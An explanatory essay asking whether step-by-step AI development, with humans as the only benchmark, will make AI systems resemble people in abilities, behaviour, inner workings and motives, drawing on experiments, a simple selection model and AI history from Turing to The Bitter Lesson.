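# Whether step-by-step development will make AI systems resemble humans

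## What would it mean for an AI system to resemble a human?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Developers have only one high-level intelligence to compare their machines with, the human one, and some people conclude that systems which improve step by step under that comparison will come to resemble humans. Whether they will, and in which respects, matters because everyone has a lifetime's practice in predicting other people. That practice carries over to AI systems if they turn out like people. Otherwise it misleads, and experiments already give some idea of how.

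*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment that gave people economic problems about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. The subjects first chose for themselves and then, for a bonus, predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the model's actual choice.

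If the AI's choice differs from the average human choice by *b*, people expect a difference of only *r* × *b*, where *r* is 1 if they see the AI as it is and 0 if they take it for an average person. Predictions closer to the human choice than to the AI's imply an *r* below one half. In the model that He and colleagues use, the loss from a bad decision grows with the square of the gap, so a user with an *r* of one half expects only a quarter of the loss that the AI's bias will cause, and may hand over decisions they should have made themselves. Experience with such systems did not seem to improve the predictions. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and He and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones may behave more as people expect.

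The same habit affects judgements of ability. Suppose a model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who sees it succeed at the harder subject will trust it with the easier one, as would be sensible with a student. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected almost 19,000 cases in which people saw one of a model's answers and either revised their opinion of the model or didn't. When mistakes had serious consequences, the more capable models of the time could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people became overconfident after seeing only a little of what the models could do.

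### Human-level and human-like

Much confusion comes from treating "human-level" and "human-like" as synonyms, though a system can be either without being the other. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls a system human-level if it matches or beats people's accuracy on a task, by whatever method. A human-like system resembles people in the pattern of its answers: it makes similar errors, it is unsure about similar questions, and its answers vary as answers do across a population of people.

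A schoolchild and a pocket calculator illustrate the difference. Both give 225 for 478 − 253. For 325 − 74, the calculator gives 251, but the child may well write 351 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, regardless of which number it belongs to. A child who follows this rule will apply it again. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for AI tutors, includes an invented pupil whose eight subtraction answers all follow from this rule. The pupil gets the two problems that need no borrowing right and the other six wrong, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

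The calculator has a weak spot too. *Small-data computing* (2017) explains that calculators conventionally keep a fixed number of digits. A machine that keeps twelve has no room for the 1 in 10²⁰ + 1, so if someone adds 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it shows 0. A child who understands the question can see that the answer is 1. (This flaw can be fixed. Asterisk's *The Impossible Calculator* recounts that Google turned to the computer scientist Hans Boehm for its calculator, and the one in Android 6.0 uses a different kind of arithmetic that guarantees accurate results.) A test of sums like 478 − 253 would have given the child and the calculator the same score, without showing where either would fail.

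Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, can fail in a way that neither the child's rule nor the calculator's shortage of digits explains. In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight models and found that the subtraction errors were concentrated where the second number was larger than the first. The models often produced the right digits but left out the minus sign, even though measurements showed that their internal states encoded that the result should be negative.

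A system that knows the right method may still struggle to imitate a child's wrong one. *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) tested nine language models by showing each one a pupil's worked mistake and asking it to predict the same pupil's answer to a differently phrased problem. The models solved 66% of problems correctly when asked for the right answer, but predicted the pupil's wrong answer only 40% of the time. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied models that played young pupils so that teachers could practise on them, and found that the models repeatedly broke role by knowing too much. In the subtraction lessons, 67% of the lapses consisted of knowledge or methods that the pupil should not have had. This figure comes only from transcripts in which human annotators had already spotted a lapse, so it does not measure how common lapses are.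 More capable models generally lapsed less, so greater ability does not always make a model worse at imitating a human.

Benchmarks mostly measure whether a system performs at a human level, and some that seem to measure whether it resembles humans do not. Ying and colleagues gave people questions from nine well-known benchmarks on matters such as irony, humour and moral judgement. On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When judging whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. A system with a perfect score on that task would answer quite differently from the participants.

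Human-likeness is also not always desirable. Ying and colleagues want it for subjective questions, which have no correct answer apart from what people think, and for systems that must be predictable because they work alongside people. In theorem proving, copying human errors would do harm. Human-likeness can also conflict with accuracy. In practical Turing tests in 2008 and 2012, where judges tried to tell machines from people in conversation, perfect spelling often gave the machine away, according to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025).

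### Abilities, behaviour, inner workings and motives

Ying and colleagues define human-likeness by behaviour, while *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) defines it as thinking the way humans do, so a system could meet one definition but not the other. The neuroscientist David Marr, whose scheme Ying and colleagues borrow, described any information-processing system at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedures and representations it uses, and its physical machinery. A system can resemble humans at one level but not at another. For predicting AI systems, it is more practical to divide resemblance into abilities, behaviour, inner workings and motives, because the evidence for each is different.

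A system's abilities are what it can do and how well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. In this ability the models resemble the world's best young mathematicians, but the result doesn't show whether they resemble them in any other way.

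Behaviour is the observable way a system performs a task, including its mistakes and hesitations. A system needs very little ability to match human behaviour, at least within a narrow range. Chen and colleagues turned 101 documented misconceptions into small computer programs. One of them calculates 408 − 384 as 124, just as a pupil would who borrows from the hundreds and forgets to reduce them. Although the program can do nothing but such sums, nobody could tell its answers to them from the pupil's.

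A system's inner workings are the processes that lead from question to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. The model answers 95 and, when asked how, describes the school method of carrying the 1. A person would offer the same answer and explanation. The researchers found, however, that the model used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. They warn that their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Adults adding in their heads may also estimate first, so the model's method differs from the school method but not necessarily from every method people use. Conversely, a system whose inner workings are organised like a human's may perform far below human level.

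Motives are what a system pursues. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) imagine a household robot that cleans, watches the alarm and cooks. It correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious and serves it for dinner. The robot bears the family no ill will, but it has a cook's abilities without the attachments every human cook would have. A more capable robot might have even stranger motives that no human has. A dog is the opposite case because it lacks its owners' intellectual abilities but, on Sarma and Hay's account of mammals, shares their capacity for attachment, playfulness and anger.

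### How developers make a current system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The units are called neurons after brain cells, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the biological inspiration as loose. A network learns to translate or subtract without anyone writing down the rules. A training algorithm runs examples through it and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the connection strengths to improve the next attempt.

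In pretraining, the first stage, a language model learns to predict how a text continues by training on an immense body of mostly human writing. This takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text but does not yet behave as a dependable assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. Developers may train it further on examples of the work they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The source of the score matters a good deal for resemblance to humans. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which outputs people prefer. For mathematics and programming, developers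 often base the score on something a computer can verify, such as whether the answer is correct, so a solution earns the same score whether or not a person would have thought of it.

AI development is incremental because developers improve both models and training methods through repeated changes and tests. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications, and they keep correcting it after release. To improve training methods, researchers make a variant of an existing method, test it, keep it if it does better, and start the next variant from there.

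In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described handing the whole cycle to an AI agent. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days on training a small language model and found 20 changes that shortened the training time. The same changes sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to work like this, with swarms of agents testing ideas on small models and trying the best ones on larger and larger models. Some critics objected that similar automated searches had been in use for years. They may be right, in which case the cycle is more ordinary than the excitement about Karpathy's post suggested.

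The test used to judge each change determines where the cycle leads. Karpathy's agent had to make training more efficient, so whether a change made the small model more or less like a person would not have counted. If the test is instead how much people enjoy talking to the model, some kinds of likeness may well improve its score. Anyone who argues that step-by-step improvement leads towards human-like systems, including on the grounds that humans are the only available comparison, therefore has to specify which tests developers use and what those tests reward.

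### Anthropomorphic bias and anthropomorphic design

People who expect AI systems to be human-like are often told that they are anthropomorphising. Sarma and Hay distinguish two senses of this word. One is anthropomorphic bias, the default assumption that an arbitrary AI system will behave in human-like ways. They observe that this bias nearly always comes with an assumption of malice, as in films where machines set out to enslave humanity. They argue that the goals of a system with human cognitive capacity need not agree with human goals or oppose them, and might have nothing to do with people.

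Anthropomorphic design is the project of building a particular system that shares important features with the human mind. Sarma and Hay think this may be necessary if AI is to have values that people can accept. They propose starting with the emotions that humans share with other mammals. These would give the system a rough initial version of human values, which it would then refine by observing what people do. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, add that people might find a system with a human-inspired structure easier to understand.

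The opposite error, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against, is to dismiss an ability because a machine does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. This would be like denying that a calculator can subtract because it never learned to borrow. Unequal tests encourage this mistake, as human participants often get instructions and practice trials that models do not.

Whether AI systems will resemble humans is a separate question from whether people are biased towards assuming so or whether developers should design for it. A person can assume resemblance without evidence and be right, and developers who only want a higher score can build a human-like system unintentionally. Sarma and Hay's warning concerns an *arbitrary* AI system, but the systems that companies release are far from arbitrary, because they have learned from human writing and passed many rounds of tests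 that developers chose.

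## Why would having only humans to compare with make AI systems human-like?

If tests steer the development of AI systems, and developers can only draw those tests from what humans do, the systems might drift towards humans without anyone intending it. People who find this convincing rarely spell out the steps. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Humans are the only known high-level intelligence.
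2. Developers who work incrementally need a target and a measure of progress.
3. They take both from humans, because they have no other example.
4. Selecting systems that resemble humans in what the tests measure also makes them resemble humans in what the tests leave out.

Premise 1 shows only that a human-like design works. People combine high-level intelligence with human behaviour, human brains and human motives, but other combinations may also be possible. The argument also depends heavily on the word "high-level". Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, point out that dogs have cognition too, and that a machine with a dog's abilities would be an interesting challenge for AI. A developer trying to build one could compare it with many animals.

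Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, since nobody can keep the better of two variants without some idea of what "better" means. But not every comparison with humans helps a developer choose between variants. Hayes and Ford object that the Turing test, which seems the natural measure of human-likeness, registers only complete success. In the party game on which Alan Turing modelled the test, a man tries to pass as a woman, and one who is unconvincing in a tenth of his remarks will almost always lose. So if all ten of a developer's variants fail, the test doesn't show which one to build on. Tests with finely graded scores suit incremental work better, and an easy way to get such scores is to count the tasks a system completes, which measures its abilities.

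Premise 3 directly supports resemblance in abilities, but it supports resemblance in behaviour only where the test takes account of how a system does the task. For example, in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) replaces the Turing test with two imaginary jobs, each of which a machine should do as well as a person could be expected to. One is to look after an ageing man in his home, and the other is to plan a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever designed one. The care robot may have senses that no human has, but it must still imagine how the man sees the room in order to direct his attention, and it must know what to whisper to his daughter when he is in a bad mood. The job calls for some human-like behaviour because it consists of dealing with people. It requires few motives beyond looking after the man and keeping itself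 in working order, and it doesn't specify how the machine must work internally.

Premise 4 therefore has to supply everything else: human-like inner workings, human-like motives, and human-like behaviour in situations that no test covers.

### Early versions of the argument

The AI researcher Deniz Yuret (1996) used the name *Naturality Argument* for the argument that AI researchers should try to build something like humans, because humans are the only examples of human-level intelligence in the world. It has a short section in *The binding roots of symbolic AI*, which lists several kinds of argument for and against approaches to AI. The paper reviews Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. Cyc's staff typed in, piece by piece, the background knowledge that a person needs to understand a newspaper.

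Yuret reports that some researchers reply that they know too little about the brain, and that the evidence about it may be open to other interpretations. Others reply that they want to understand intelligence in general and have no special interest in the human kind. Yuret thought the dispute was somewhat religious and of little use in settling anything.

Both replies address a recommendation, whereas premise 4 is a prediction about what happens when nobody tries to copy the brain. Ignorance of the brain is a good reason not to try to copy it. But a developer can keep the best of ten variants without knowing why it is the best, so human-like inner workings could in principle arise without anyone understanding the human ones. A researcher who cares only about intelligence in general still needs a test, and may well borrow one from humans.

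Yuret preferred a different route to human-like systems, which another section of the review calls the *Pragmatic Argument*. Many problems in AI are intractable, meaning that the computation needed to solve them exactly grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical. People still cope with such problems when it matters. They have to act in real time and pick out what is relevant from a great deal of knowledge, and they see some things immediately but are very slow at others. Yuret suggested that these constraints hold clues to building systems with similar strengths and weaknesses. On this view, machines would come to resemble people by working under similar limits. A pocket calculator doesn't face these limits when doing arithmetic, and its performance is nothing like a person's.

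Cyc shows that aiming at a human ability need not make a system work the way humans do. Its builders wanted it to have human common sense, but it stored its knowledge as explicit statements in a single uniform framework and drew conclusions mainly by deduction. Yuret considered the goal respectable and blamed these design principles for the project's shortcomings. R. V. Guha, who had co-led the project with Lenat, said after leaving that the attempt to create real common sense had failed, though Lenat remained optimistic. Yuret did not expect a case like this to settle which approach is right, since researchers can usually patch a method to handle a counterexample, and critics can then find another.

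Two decades after Yuret, Brooks made the same observation. He accepts that a machine may not need to work anything like a human to reach human-level intelligence. But for now humans are "the only model we have", and he expects researchers to learn a lot more from studying them. In the companion essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, he adapts the Bible to say that man created AI in his own image, or at least that it started out that way.

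Other writers supplied the incremental part of the argument. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* proposes developing robot intelligence in small steps as computers grow more powerful, in an accelerated parallel to biological evolution. It argues that because natural intelligence evolved through a chain of viable organisms, artificial intelligence could develop in the same way, without any great theory. Cannell (2010), in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, assumed that a design loosely inspired by the brain would be reasonably efficient. None of these writers argues for premise 4 as it stands. Yuret and Brooks wrote about what researchers should study or build, and claiming that likeness will spread from the features developers test to those they don't is a further step.

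### Does likeness spread?

Premise 4 needs a connection between test scores and human-likeness, because two things that share one property need not share any other. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point when he mocked such reasoning as "science by voodoo doll". He was criticizing the hope that a neural network would think because it is built a little like a brain, which he compared to building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to get up and walk. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, quotes the passage as an example of a confident theoretical dismissal that experience overturned, since neural networks turned out to work very well. Yudkowsky was right that no law guarantees further similarities, but properties can still occur together when something connects them.

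An invented example makes the requirement exact. A developer produces ten variants of a model, tests them and keeps the one with the highest score. The variants also differ in human-likeness, which nobody measures. Suppose that test scores and human-likeness both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and express each in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread around an average. Let *r* now stand for the correlation between the two, which is 1 if they rise together in exact proportion, 0 if neither helps to predict the other, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

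A variant that scores *s* standard deviations above average will, on average, be *r* × *s* standard deviations above average in human-likeness. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Keeping the best scorer therefore changes human-likeness by an expected *r* × 1.54:

| Correlation *r* | Expected change in one round | After five rounds |
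|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.77 | +3.85 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | −0.31 | −1.54 |

The last column assumes that each new set of variants inherits the winner's human-likeness on average and varies as widely as the previous set. Testing a hundred variants per round instead of ten increases the effect by only about 60%. The best score is then about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so at *r* = 0.5 a round adds 1.25 standard deviations of human-likeness instead of 0.77. Testing more variants also makes the loss larger when *r* is negative, and it has no effect when *r* is 0.

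Whether the systems become more human-like therefore depends on the sign of *r* and on how long that sign lasts. If the variants differ in how much they have learned from people, that learning may raise both their scores and their human-likeness, making *r* positive. If they differ in some technical setting that speeds up training, as the variants in Karpathy's experiments did, *r* could easily be close to 0. It may also be negative. Hayes and Ford argue that the most useful programs are often valuable because they are unlike people, and that human cognition is not in short supply. A test of what people find difficult might then favour the less human-like variants.

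*r* might start out positive and later turn negative for a simple reason. Suppose people typically get 80 questions right on a test of 100 and give a characteristic wrong answer to each of the other 20. A system that gets hardly anything right agrees with people on very little, so at first almost any improvement makes its answers more human-like. A system with 80 correct answers may agree with people on all 100 questions, if it makes their mistakes, or on only 60, if it fails on 20 questions that people get right. But a system with a perfect score agrees with people on exactly 80, so one that had matched people completely would have to become less like them to score any higher.

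If *r* were 0.5 for five rounds and then switched to −0.2, it would take twelve or thirteen more rounds to undo the gain in human-likeness. A developer who stopped early would end up with a much more human-like system than one who carried on.

The example treats human-likeness as a single quantity, but abilities, behaviour, inner workings and motives each have their own correlation with the test. Scores can correlate positively with one of these and not with another, even when the two correlate positively with each other. Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with human-like behaviour, which in turn has a correlation of 0.5 with human-like motives. The correlation between scores and motives could then be anything from −0.5 to 1, so picking high scorers could favour less human-like motives. In general, if the two known correlations are *a* and *b*, the third lies within √((1 −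 *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) of *a* × *b*. When *a* and *b* are both positive, the third is certain to be positive only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1, for instance if both exceed about 0.71.

Even a test of human-likeness can reward the wrong thing. Hayes and Ford describe a program that won the Loebner competition, a contest based on the Turing test. It was designed to mistype a word occasionally, then correct it at the speed of a human typist. People make typing errors because their fingers slip, but this program's errors were meant to impress a judge. Hayes and Ford conclude that the test calls for an artificial con artist, always aware of the impression it is making and careful to hide any inhuman talent. Selecting systems by such a test would improve the behaviour it measures, but might make the process behind that behaviour less like that of an ordinary person in conversation.

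### Aircraft and birds

The best-known objection to building AI on the human model is that aircraft do not fly like birds. Hayes and Ford write that birds were once the only available examples of flight, as humans were the only examples of cognition in Turing's day, and inventors copied what they saw. Some put beaks on their machines. Otto Lilienthal based the wings and tails of his gliders on bird anatomy, and around 1900 someone obtained an American patent for a flying suit with feathers. Hayes and Ford think this made sense at the time, because nobody knew how birds flew. The beak might have been essential for stability, and copying as much as possible was one way to find out what mattered.

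Rapid progress in flight came when inventors stopped imitating birds and set themselves separate practical goals. The Wright brothers worked one by one on the power-to-weight ratio, lift, sideways stability, and the control of pitch and yaw. They used box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins, none of which birds have.

This case damages the argument more than people who cite it usually notice, because the Wrights also worked step by step. They had a target and ways to measure progress, and the result was still not much like a bird. Premise 3 is the one that failed, because an inventor can time a flight or measure its length without a bird to compare it with. Some intellectual tasks also have independent measures, such as whether a program runs or a proof is valid. For other tasks, such as judging whether a remark is supportive, the only standard is what people think. Developers have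 to use human judgment as the measure for those tasks, and the history of aviation gives them little guidance there.

Aircraft do resemble birds in some ways. Nearly all birds depend on the aerofoil, the wing shape that produces lift, but Hayes and Ford explain that engineers did not get the idea from birds, because a real bird's wing is too complex and flexible to suggest it. Engineers found it by experimenting with artificial flyers, and only then could anyone recognise a gull's wing as an aerofoil. Aircraft and birds share this shape because the same air acts on both. *Artificial Intelligence: building birds out of beer cans*, a 1987 paper, used the comparison with flight to propose a science of AI modelled on aerodynamics, with general laws of intelligence that apply to people and machines. If such laws exist, AI systems will share some of their inner workings with people whatever tests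 developers choose, though perhaps no more than a jet shares with a gull.

Brooks often hears the aircraft objection and considers it only partly right. Birds influenced the Wright brothers in several ways, and the study of flying animals still informs aircraft design, as with the winglets on the wingtips of jets. Aircraft carry people faster and further than anything more bird-like would, but he thinks being a little more bird-like would have some advantages, since nobody can take off from the ground and perch in a tall tree.

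Brooks also wants AI to be human-like because it has to work with people, whereas aircraft don't have to work with birds. He expects people to reject machines that they cannot understand or empathize with. If he is right, AI systems need some resemblance to humans to do their job, which is a reason to expect it in the behaviour that users see. Users can't directly see the inner workings, so this pressure shapes those workings only if they affect something users notice.

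### The space of possible minds

Another objection is that many other kinds of mind could exist. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea of a space of possible minds to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman. He treats every mind as software and shows that there are infinitely many of them. Yudkowsky popularised the idea with a map in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (Yudkowsky, 2008). All humans fit into a tiny dot on it, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. The dot is surrounded by minds that would be cleverer than people but still recognisable as people, then by whatever those might grow into, and then by all other possible minds. Yudkowsky writes that two AI designs might be less similar to each other than a person is to a petunia.

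Yudkowsky considers only the possible minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or less. A claim that *all* such minds behave in a certain way has two to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that *at least one* does has as many chances to be true. He therefore warns against claiming that every possible mind does something or that none does, and wants people to explain a particular mind's behaviour by how it is made. Predicting an AI's behaviour by imagining oneself in its place will usually give a wrong and anthropomorphic answer.

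This is a strong case against anthropomorphic bias towards an arbitrary AI system. It has much less force against the four premises, because developers try variants of a design that works, and the correlation *r* depends only on those few variants. An argument from sheer numbers would also prove things that are false. *Counting Arguments and AI* gives the example of phone autocorrect. There are far too many possible corrections to check at each key press, yet autocorrect works, because it doesn't search through them all.

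Pope goes further and argues that the minds people could build in the near future are fairly similar to one another and to human minds. He gives two reasons. First, the learning methods that perform best resemble the brain's, which he describes as training a model of the environment mostly by prediction, with a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning. Researchers found these methods mostly by looking for whatever handled language well, not by trying to imitate the brain. Second, the training data come largely from human writing, which should make the systems more human-like than the learning methods alone would.

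As evidence that the region is small, Pope cites research in which an image-recognition network with nearly 30 million adjustable connections could learn its task even though training varied only 40 quantities. Other researchers had joined parts of separately trained networks and found that the combination worked. These results suggest that similar training produces similar networks, but they don't compare networks with people, and a small region can still be far from the human dot. Only Pope's two reasons bear on that distance, and neither depends on developers using humans as their standard. If efficient learning methods resemble the brain's anyway, AI systems will turn out somewhat human-like even if every test measures something unrelated to people. The description of the methods also dates from 2023, and it fits a system less well the more of its training consists of reinforcement learning.

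### Learning from a single example

Humans, the only known example of high-level intelligence, sleep, have childhoods, belong to groups and fear injury. From this example alone, nobody can tell which of these features intelligence needs and which merely came along with it. People studying flight could compare birds with bats, which have neither feathers nor beaks, and conclude that a flying machine needed neither. AI developers have no second species with human-level intelligence to compare with humans.

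The statistician Jacob Steinhardt ran into this problem when trying to forecast future AI systems. His *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) uses the word "anchor" for a class of things similar enough to future systems to base predictions on. Current machine-learning systems are the obvious anchor, but new abilities can't be predicted from them. To predict those, he suggests using humans as an anchor and looking for things that people do well and current systems do badly. His list in January 2022 included using tools such as search engines and programming, learning a subject from a single reading of a textbook, and pursuing plans over months. This worked at least for tool use, since the agent in Karpathy's experiments spent two days writing and running code. That success concerns only abilities, and Steinhardt warns that using humans as an anchor can lead people to exaggerate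 the similarity in other respects. His third anchor is the thought experiment, such as asking what a perfect optimiser would do.

A commenter on the post called the fear of anthropomorphising AI a ridiculous blind spot. The commenter argued that humans are almost the only things comparable to an artificial system that thinks, so the comparison is justified here if anywhere. The commenter added that people who expected AI to be human-like had made better predictions, foreseeing the success of brain-inspired networks, the need for a long education, and many human-like limitations. Steinhardt replied that humans provide only one data point, while complex systems such as economies and ecosystems provide many. He also suspected that intuitions about people already shape how everyone thinks about intelligent agents, so forecasters give humans too much weight unless they deliberately consider something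 else.

Another participant pointed to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misidentify them completely. This seemed to show that something alien was going on inside the network. Others answered with an experiment in which people looked at such images, including some that resembled noise, and guessed the network's answer more often than chance. The participants who discussed the experiment still thought that people were probably harder to fool. The evidence therefore showed both a similarity and a difference between people and networks, and knowing that humans are the only comparison did not help predict either.

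The exchange also partly answered the problem of having only one example, because humans differ from one another. One commenter observed that social drives vary enormously in strength between people, including people with autism and sociopaths, and that people of every sort can be clever and competent. If people with such different drives can all be intelligent, intelligence presumably doesn't require any particular strength of those drives, and developers who select for competence alone have no obvious reason to end up with the typical human level. But comparing people only helps with traits that vary among them, so it can't show whether a mind could do without a childhood, which every human has.

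In a follow-up, *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt gave current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2 and humans 0.3, which is about 3% of the total across his nine anchors. He explained that a broad class deserves more weight than a single example. A commenter objected that no such number makes sense without a more specific question, because future systems will probably be like humans in some respects and unlike them in others. Steinhardt agreed that specific disagreements are better, but defended the list as a quick way to reveal hidden ones. The objection seems right for the purposes of premise 4. Someone can reasonably give humans far more than 3% when predicting which tasks a system will master next, but might give them very little when predicting how it will add two numbers.

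## What have AI researchers aimed at since 1950?

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about what developers do, so we can check them against the field's history. AI researchers have described their goal in terms of people from the beginning. But some aimed at human-level results and others at human-like thinking, and only the second aim leads directly to human-like systems. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) complain that the field has often confused human intelligence with human psychology as a whole. They list several reasons for trying to match human intelligence. A scientific reason is to learn how people think, which requires a machine that works as people do. An economic reason is to hand over dangerous or expensive work, which requires only a machine that can do the work.

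### Turing's game and the child machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, receives the answer 105,621. The correct sum is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but a player who always answered such sums instantly and correctly would soon seem like a machine.

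The game therefore rewards human-like behaviour, including slowness and errors. Turing acknowledged that a machine might fail it while doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his arithmetic. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not worry anyone if some machine can play the game well anyway. On that view, playing well is good evidence of intelligence, though a machine could fail and still be intelligent.

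Turing cared much less about inner workings. His rules allow machines whose builders cannot properly explain how they work because they designed them by experiment. He also called the use of electricity in both brains and computers a very superficial similarity, since Charles Babbage had planned an equivalent computer that was entirely mechanical. The hope he expresses at the end of the paper, that machines will compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", is about what machines can do.

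The same paper contains an early account of incremental improvement. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people might program a machine for the game by hand in fifty years. To save time, he proposed programming the mind of a child and then educating it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter should teach one such machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare the two. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change to fix it.

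Premises 2 and 3 fit this plan well, since the target is an adult human mind and the measure is whether the teacher is satisfied. But Turing did not expect the teacher to know much about what went on inside the pupil. He also observed that learned processes never produce completely certain results, so a machine that has learned will make mistakes without anyone coaching it to. These need not be mistakes that people make, as with the language models that learned arithmetic but leave out minus signs.

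### Programs built to think like people

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made human-like problem solving an aim they could test. Their first well-known program, the Logic Theorist of 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous treatise on logic. They wanted its successor, the General Problem Solver, to reach its answers the way people do. They asked students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and compared the transcripts step by step with the program's record of its work. The title of their 1961 report, which Dietrich and colleagues quote, calls the General Problem Solver "a program that simulates human thought".

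The program identified the difference between the present situation and the goal, then looked for an action that would reduce it. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. The car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes the next goal. The students' remarks often followed this pattern, but one student went back over a step and decided that he should have applied a rule to only one side of the expression. The program had no way to reconsider a step. Newell and Simon treated such mismatches as faults even when the program solved the problem, because they wanted it to solve problems the way people do.

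Later researchers extended the approach from single programs to cognitive architectures. An architecture is a fixed set of mechanisms, such as memories and a procedure for choosing the next step, that is supposed to underlie all thinking, so that only the knowledge differs from task to task. Soar, which Newell built with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, served both aims. When Soar's knowledge doesn't determine the next step, it sets up a smaller problem and stores the solution as a rule so that it can act immediately next time. This is a useful way for a machine to learn, and it also reproduces a known feature of human practice, that people speed up quickly at first and then more gradually. ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed, is tied more closely to psychology experiments. It takes about a twentieth of a second of simulated time to apply one rule, so its users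 can compare its predicted reaction times and errors with those of people in experiments.

The two aims can conflict, as Cassimatis argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem*. A model can fit human data very well without explaining how people do anything clever. Anderson's models matched brain activity during algebra, but Cassimatis reports him saying that such models only cover cases where the steps are set in advance, not those where people must work out a solution themselves.

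Fitting a program to human data may even slow progress towards human-level ability. Cassimatis imagines a program that discusses a person's schedule as competently as a human assistant. If its reaction times and error rates differed from a human's, its builders could spend years running experiments on each of its dozens of components and adjusting them to fit. This wouldn't make the program any better at its job, so developers who are paid to build one will skip the work.

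This research tradition took both its target and its measures from people, consistent with premise 3. But its history gives some reason to doubt premise 4, the claim that systems that resemble people on the tests will also resemble them in ways the tests don't measure. Newell, Simon and Anderson had to collect transcripts and reaction times because a program's success at a task was such weak evidence that it worked as people do. That doesn't refute premise 4, since they wanted a much closer match than the premise requires.

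### Chess and the bitter lesson

Chess attracted researchers with either aim. In 1958 Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw described a chess program that examined only a few moves, each for a reason such as protecting the king. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Grandmasters who think aloud seem to consider at most a few hundred positions before a move. Although Deep Blue chose its moves very differently from a grandmaster, Kasparov found some of its play in the second game so human that he suspected a person had intervened.

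People also had a limited part in measuring Deep Blue. Kasparov set the level it had to reach, but the rules of chess determined the winner, regardless of playing style. The computer scientist Richard Sutton recalls in an essay that the result dismayed most computer-chess researchers. Many of them had tried to build human understanding of chess into their programs, and they objected that people do not search the way Deep Blue did.

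Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, sees this as one case of a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system. This always helps in the short term, but later progress slows, and the breakthrough comes from a general method that uses far more computation. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use almost any amount of computation. Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system.

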